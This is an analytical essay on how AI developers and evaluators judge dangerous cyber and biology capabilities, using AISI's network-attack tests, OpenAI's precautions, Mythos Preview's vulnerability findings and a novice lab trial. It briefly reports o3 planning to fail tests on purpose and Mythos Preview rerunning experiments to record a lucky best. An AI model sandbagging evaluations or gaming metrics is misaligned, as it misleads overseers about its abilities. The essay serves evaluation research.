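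Cooling Tower also shows why AISI was right to interpret failure cautiously. The network includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, and the first checkpoint could not complete it. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within weeks, a newer version of the same model completed the network.

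### What the simulated network lacked

A real company's security staff might notice an intruder and shut it out. AISI's network had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

These omissions could matter a great deal over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would end the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed to the end, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. Repeated attempts would also be riskier, because a failed one might prompt the company to fix the weakness.

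AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to test models against active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for the same kind of test, but notes that it is much more complex and expensive.

The test could also have understated what the model can do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that point. An attacker with more money could let the model continue.

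The simulation resembles organisations with weak security, so a warning to them is still justified. AISI advises them to install security updates promptly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. They should do these things anyway, so the advice doesn't depend on a precise success rate. It is harder to decide whether a developer should withhold a valuable model.

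### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H is the expected harm that the precaution would prevent if the model has it, and C is the cost of the precaution. Dividing both sides by H gives C/H, the lowest probability that justifies acting.

Suppose a developer is considering safeguards that would cost $50 million, including engineering work, lost customers and refused legitimate requests. If the model has the dangerous capability, releasing it without safeguards carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. The safeguards would prevent three quarters of that, or $150 million. The developer should add the safeguards if the probability that the model has the capability is above 50/150, or one in three.

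Before any testing, the developer puts the probability at 10%, so the expected benefit is $15 million, which doesn't justify the cost. The model then completes one realistic test, and evaluators give that result a likelihood ratio of 20. This raises the probability to about 69% and the expected benefit to about $103 million, roughly twice the cost. A ratio of only 5 would raise the probability to about 36%, still just enough to justify the cost.

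So the developer may have to act on evidence that wouldn't convince a scientist. If the possible attack were ten times as damaging, the threshold would drop to about 3%, and the developer should add the safeguards before seeing any demonstration. But if the only effective precaution were to cancel the model at a cost of $500 million, even certainty wouldn't justify it under the original estimate of harm. The developer therefore has to do the calculation separately for each precaution.

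Someone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so the estimate of harm needs as much support as the estimate of capability. People who accept the same demonstration can still disagree about what to do because they expect different amounts of harm, and rerunning the test won't settle that difference.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. More testing is worthwhile if its result could change the decision and the delay would do little harm. A developer can add safeguards while the tests continue and relax them later, whereas it can't undo a serious attack.

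### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer, and as a precaution treated it as having "High" capability in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has this level of capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had treated a model as High in biology.

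The test results were mixed.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | The best score of any model tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Above the 63% of a strong PhD-level scientist, but not above the experts' consensus score of 80% |
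| Ten questions needing extensive literature searches | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |

The last result is the most striking, but it rests on ten questions. An agent with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, which was o3's average, would get at least four right about 5% of the time. The testers had also deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overall difference between the models.

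OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought the agent could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so this evidence was worrying but didn't show that the model had crossed it.

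OpenAI says it acted because its previous models were "already on the cusp". Each new model might add only a little, but enough small steps would eventually cross the threshold. This is a good argument against waiting for one dramatic demonstration, because gradual progress might never produce one, though it doesn't show that this particular model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI didn't publish a probability or an estimate of harm, so outsiders can't check the decision against the formula. But the precaution was fairly mild, since OpenAI still launched the product. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. Because a biological attack could kill a great many people, even a small probability of the capability would justify these safeguards.

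In *Risky Business*, NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again without definitive evidence.

"OpenAI treated the model as High" describes a decision about safeguards. It doesn't mean OpenAI found that the model could turn a novice into a bioweapons maker. Showing that would require a study comparing what novices achieve with and without the model.

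### False alarms cost something

Precautions also burden people who want to use a model for good purposes. Security staff have to search their own systems for weaknesses, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic had to set up a programme that exempts approved security professionals from some of its safeguards. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme to three levels of access on 6 October 2026. That reduces the burden, but people still have to apply and qualify, which may be hardest for independent researchers and small organisations.

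False alarms may also make people less likely to believe the next warning. C should include both effects, which can be large enough to rule out a precaution.

But a policy can be right on average even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the developer in the example faces ten models, each with a 36% chance of being dangerous. Adding safeguards to all ten costs $500 million, and about six of the models won't need them. The safeguards on the others would still be expected to prevent about $540 million of harm, so later finding that six models were harmless wouldn't show that the policy was a mistake.

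### Developers gain from impressive demonstrations

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's capabilities, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 drew suspicion for this reason. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

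Anthropic did not release the model generally. It gave access through Project Glasswing to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He objects that journalists repeated the company's claims uncritically, and that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it.

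Anthropic has a legitimate reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document and, in practice, unique to it. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash and so existed in April. The hashes prevent Anthropic from adding discoveries after the fact, but they don't show how much human help the model had or how many attempts failed.

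Independent checks give better reassurance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. Few of the assessed flaws were therefore false alarms, but the model had overrated the severity of many.

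A "real" flaw may still be unimportant. Anthropic says on its disclosure dashboard that the count includes flaws the software's maintainers may not plan to fix, for example because the code isn't normally reachable. It considers the number of fixes a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixes about five months into the project, out of 26,153 claimed findings of all severities. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245.

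The small number of fixes, which Schneier finds suspicious, isn't strong evidence against the model's ability. Maintainers have to write and test each fix, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. VulnCheck's figures also show that Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of its findings to maintainers.

Readers who suspect a developer's motives should give less weight to its own claims. But AISI had no product to sell, and Mythos Preview showed a related ability in AISI's simulated network attack. Even someone who ignored everything Anthropic published would have good reason to think Mythos Preview is dangerous to weakly defended networks.

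### Smaller models and the same flaws

Other critics accept that Mythos Preview found the flaws but doubt that it was the only model that could. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by giving smaller models the relevant pieces of code. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem. Fort has a stake in the result too, because his company, AISLE (no relation to AISI), sells a competing service and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

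Critics quickly objected to the set-up. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to looking for a needle after someone has removed nearly all of the hay, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right code first.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Someone pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after it had been fixed. Fort then gave six models both versions, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. A report was only 1.5 times as likely in these runs when the flaw was present as when it was absent, so it was weak evidence of a flaw. One of the six models made no mistakes on either version. Fort published these results and concluded that the surrounding system has to catch the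 false alarms.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the task somewhat harder. They gave three models the file containing each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, but did not show them where in the file the flaw was. The files could be thousands of lines long. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

| Model | Attempts that found the intended flaw | Flaws reported |
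|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 16 |
| "Claude Opus 4.7" | 1 of 18 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 21 |

The second model's label is probably wrong, because the version they list is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The results for Kimi K2, a model that anyone can download, are the most useful comparison with Fort's. Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort gave it the relevant function, but missed it in all three attempts when given the whole file. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that isolating the code accounted for much of Kimi K2's success in Fort's tests.

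GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two. While looking for that FFmpeg flaw, it also once reported a different flaw on the list, which David and Gervais rightly recorded but did not count as a success. So another model could make at least some of these discoveries, though GPT-5.5 is not a small model.

Its failures on the other flaws are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is special, because David and Gervais didn't run Mythos Preview on the same test. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs costing just under $20,000 in total. If only a few of those runs found it, Mythos Preview might well have missed it in three attempts too. David and Gervais say the public evidence doesn't yet separate the model's ability from the search system and budget behind it.

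AISLE responded to the complaint about isolated code by building a tool that searches a whole codebase. *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent check by clearbluejar over about 50 files, found that two downloadable models at first seemed to miss the flaw, but a re-run put that result in doubt. Detecting a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, because the experimenter knows where to search and which warning to take seriously.

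Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in developing exploits, which means turning flaws into working attacks. It was unsure whether the model was also an advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

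Curl, a program for transferring data, provides a small test of this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the earlier tools had found most of what Mythos Preview could find there. But curl is unusually well checked, so the result may not carry over to neglected software.

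Whether Mythos Preview is unique affects the value of restricting access to it, but not the claim that it is dangerous. If cheap models can do the same things, there is more danger. But an attacker who can download an equally good model loses nothing when Anthropic withholds its own, so H may be close to zero even if the capability is certain.

The evidence about finding flaws is therefore a poor reason to keep Mythos Preview from the public, and the evidence about exploits is a much better one. Explaining their own motives, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried them most. Fort's small models could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't test whether any of them could produce a working attack.

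Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, so withholding Mythos Preview could only delay attackers' access to a model that capable. How much harm the delay prevented depends on how many flaws people fixed in that time.

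## Ruling out a dangerous capability

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what people had seen it do. A developer that wants to release a model without such restrictions has to support the opposite claim, that the model lacks the dangerous capability or adds little to what people can already do. A single case is much weaker evidence for this claim. One failed attempt may have been bad luck, and one novice failing with a model's help doesn't show that the next one will fail too.

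*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual ways to argue that a model's risk is low. A developer can show that the model is weaker than one it has already judged safe. It can show that the model doesn't remove a bottleneck, such as novices' lack of laboratory skills. Or it can simulate much of an attack and compare how well people do with and without the model.

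Comparing models takes the least work of these methods, but any mistake in judging the earlier model can carry over to the new one. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach the company's higher risk thresholds, largely because Claude Opus 5.5 didn't reach them and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at a specific task. Claude Haiku 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5 on most tests, but beat it on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

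### Rare successes and many attempts

Suppose a model completes an attack in 0.3% of its attempts. The chance that 100 test runs all fail is

0.997^100 ≈ 74%

so evaluators would usually see no successes at all. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a much better chance of at least one:

1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95%

A thousand attempts is a realistic number. Anthropic made about that many in the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, for just under $20,000.

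Evaluators can't easily fix this by running more tests. By the formula for repeated failures, 100 failures in a row leave open a success rate of up to 3%, which is ten times the rate in this example. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.005%, which would take about 58,000 failures in a row. That is about 58 test runs for each attempt the attacker can make, and the ratio is the same whether the attacker has ten attempts or a million.

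How much retries matter depends on the attack. Someone trying to break into a computer can often tell within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and can start another. In a laboratory, an attempt may take weeks and use up materials, and a mistake may not show until the end. But a thousand people could each make one attempt, and if each had a 0.3% chance of success, three would succeed on average.

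It helps to test the steps of an attack separately. If an attack has five independent steps and the model completes each 31% of the time, it will complete all five only about 0.3% of the time. A hundred runs of the whole attack would probably all fail, while a hundred tests of each step would make the model's ability obvious.

These calculations work only if the model is trying. A model that recognised a test could fail on purpose in all 58,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 planned to fail on purpose when it was tested on science questions.

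### Elicitation and safety margins

Good elicitation can reveal a rare success in fewer runs. If a better scaffold tripled the success rate from 0.3% to 0.9%, the chance of seeing at least one success in 100 runs would rise from 26% to 60%. More importantly, attackers may find the better scaffold themselves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a scaffold can matter. On a test of making code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore took the same model from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. During its evaluations, Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of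 the text they could take in at once. It reran the tests of Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its conclusions.

Evaluators should leave a safety margin by acting before a model's results reach the level they consider dangerous, because better prompts, better tools or larger budgets could raise those results. If a new scaffold can double a model's result, evaluators who wait until results reach that level will act too late.

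Nobody knows how large the margin should be. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy wanted evaluations to establish reliable upper limits on what an agent could do within a given budget. Its open questions included how much different improvements add and which ones should make developers retest a released model. A wider margin also causes more false alarms, so choosing its size, as with any other precaution, means weighing the harm it could prevent against the burden it imposes.

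### Failures that came too early

An evaluator also has to check whether a failed run tested the relevant skill at all. AISI's first Cooling Tower result did not test Mythos Preview's skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck before it reached them.

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built simulated security tasks with checkpoints to find out where agents fail. They designed their main task to test whether an agent can hold on to information during a long attack. The agent had to discover a randomly generated value on a small network, complete between 2 and 20 further actions, and then use the value to get the final result.

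Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15 runs, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the value it needed to remember, so those failures don't show that it forgets things. Flash succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find the value.

In the logs, Flash appeared to keep trying to log in through SSH, a remote-access protocol, when it should have been looking at the web services. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving the agent either a short hint explaining which services used which protocol or a message of the same length with no useful information. In 87 matched pairs of runs, Flash discovered the value 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% without it. The share of runs that completed the whole task rose by the same amount, from 64.4% to 94.3%.

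A developer therefore can't use the nine early failures to argue that Flash is bad at reusing information. If only 40% of runs reach the point where the agent needs a skill, 100 runs provide 40 tests of it. Failing all 40 would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 7%.

The early failures count against the claim that Flash can complete the whole task alone. But they are little reassurance if an attacker can supply the missing hint, and most people who attack computer networks could, because they know the difference between a web service and SSH.

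The diagnosis also didn't hold for a newer model. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and discovering the value no longer reliably predicted success. So a developer can't assume that a new model will fail where the last one did.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

To show that a model adds little to what people can already do, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

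The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants had to choose their own methods and materials, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

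The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

With nine completions, chance could easily have hidden a real effect or created a false one. Two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

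A few striking cases could not show whether access to a language model helped people succeed. A journalist could have interviewed one of the four people who succeeded with a model and written an alarming story about AI and home-made viruses, or interviewed one of the 73 who failed with one and written a story about hype. Neither story would account for the people who worked without a model, of whom five succeeded and 71 failed.

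#### Signs of a modest benefit

Other results favoured the language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but one significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence.

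The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who starts a task well will tend to be ahead at several later steps too.

In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with slight harm or a large benefit.

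The models may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were far harder than expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

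People making safety decisions should pay particular attention to the top of the interval. If language models enabled 2.6 times as many novices to complete such work, that could justify safeguards, even though 1.4 times as many might not.

#### What the result means for today's models

Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, developers had replaced these models.

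Newer models score higher on biology tests, but it's hard to say how much that helps a novice. Models had already outperformed experts on some of these tests before the trial, yet the benefit in the laboratory was modest. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show someone how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

Better models could still remove particular obstacles. In the DNA task, the language models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, so a model that got these right might make a large difference. Users could also get better at using the models. 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs.

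Written protocols provide some evidence that AI help has improved. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for recovering a challenging virus, and graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake that would each make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and every protocol had at least one. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and people using the older Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6, which suggests that the averages are rough, though the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day.

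The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a dangerous capability in a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The participants' work was also easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project.

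### When the tests are too easy

Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release. Quicker tests used to show that models were safe because the models failed them, but models now pass many of these tests.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic used to give models a set of research tasks, and failure was evidence that a model was below the threshold. Mythos Preview did so well that, according to Anthropic, the tasks no longer provide such evidence.

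Another threshold covers new chemical or biological weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. To assess this risk, Anthropic relies heavily on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful that help is. The table shows the main evidence for each conclusion about Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | What outsiders could check |
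|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can't replace research staff | Daily use by staff and one officer's judgement | METR, Epoch AI and other groups tested the model before release |
| AI didn't cause the faster progress that led to Mythos Preview | Interviews with the researchers involved | Some external reviewers saw details that Anthropic didn't publish |
| Mythos Preview is below the threshold for new weapons | Ratings by more than a dozen experts and a trial with ten biologists | The rating scales and a summary of the results |
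| Opus 5.5 can't replace research staff | A score on an internal test and Anthropic's view of its own progress | METR tested the model, with findings that Anthropic calls consistent |
| Opus 5.5 is below the threshold for new weapons | Expert red teaming | A short description of the weaknesses |

#### Mythos Preview and automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a model compares with the thresholds, concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff. The officer based this on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic concedes that it is "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this conclusion legible to others.

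Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. Replacing entry-level staff falls short of the threshold, so even 18 yes answers would not have shown that the model reached it. But four people in 18 is a lot to disregard when judging whether better elicitation would help. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with staff this time. It suspects that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as happened with the previous model, but if a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, the numbers can only go down.

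The speed of progress was harder to discount. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the timeline. A doubling caused by AI would cross the threshold. Anthropic says the people who made the advances confirmed that they did so without much help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

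A second argument uses staff estimates that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculates that this would less than double overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. Developers in METR's first trial badly overestimated how much AI helped them, but if Anthropic's staff did the same, their real gain would be smaller and Anthropic's conclusion would be safer. The conversion from productivity to progress is the weaker part of the argument, because it depends on Anthropic's own estimates.

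Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is the right way to examine a success, but Anthropic admits that it focused on claims that credited the model, so it could have missed contributions by the model that staff had wrongly credited to people.

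A group of outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers had too little time to let Mythos Preview run all the experiments it needed, so the result gave Anthropic only a minimum estimate of its ability, not the maximum estimate needed to rule out a capability.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, with "less confidence than for any prior model".

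#### Weapons nobody has made before

The experts rated Mythos Preview from 0 to 4 on how much it would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, which meant that its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated 4s from a third of the experts as a serious sign that the model had reached the threshold.

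Ten biologists without weapons experience then used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack on paper. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Ten failures would leave open a success rate of up to 26%, so the count proves little, and the graders' reasons are more useful. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem, a fault red teamers had also noticed.

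Anthropic also had to decide what its threshold meant. It admits that the policy's phrase about significantly helping weapons developers, if read literally, already applies to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make people generally more productive. It took the phrase to mean much greater help, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy. This interpretation is sensible, but it lets Anthropic control both the evidence and the standard.

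#### Opus 5.5 and the return of a score

For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic again had a test that the model couldn't pass, with problems drawn from real engineering work its staff had already done. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, while a model able to replace research staff would score about 85%. To reach 85%, Opus 5.5 would have to fail about a third as often.

That is a substantial margin, and a number is easier to track from one model to the next than an officer's impression. But the 85% is itself a judgement, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic chose it or how much a better scaffold would add to the score. The test may also make the threshold seem closer than it is. Staff had already identified and solved these problems, whereas a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

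The conclusion about new weapons still depends on experts. They found that Opus 5.5 had the same weaknesses that had kept its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers by relying on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice.

### Should anyone trust these judgements?

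People who work with a model every day see failures that a benchmark would miss. In one example Anthropic published, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one as a new best. This would be a serious weakness in a researcher, but a test that recorded only the fastest time would reward it. Anthropic says that several employees had spent months trying to fix problems of this kind, which makes a better prompt less likely to solve them.

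Insisting on scores would also favour tasks that a computer can grade. A model can pass all of these and still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to grade. Experts can recognise when a plausible plan would fail in practice.

The case against relying on judgement is that Anthropic benefits when it concludes that a model is below a threshold, and outsiders can't fully check its reasons. The three examples of failure it published are weak evidence for that conclusion, because staff picked them from internal reports and even a model that could replace most researchers would sometimes make embarrassing mistakes. Employees may also underestimate a model because they haven't learned to use it well.

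Anthropic could make its judgement easier to check by stating in advance what would change its mind. For example, it could say how many week-long projects a model would have to finish without correction before the officer reconsidered. It could also ask managers to assess work by models and junior staff without knowing who did it. Outside evaluators could interview employees and read a random sample of internal transcripts instead of examples the company picked. They would need much more access than they usually get, and Open Philanthropy expects tighter security to make access harder.

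Judgement is a better reason for adding a safeguard than for leaving one out. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. So it treats Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5 as if they can, and blocks such requests with automatic filters. If Anthropic is wrong, some legitimate users lose help they should have had. Automated research is a harder case, because Anthropic wants its own staff to use the models for AI research and can't simply block those requests.
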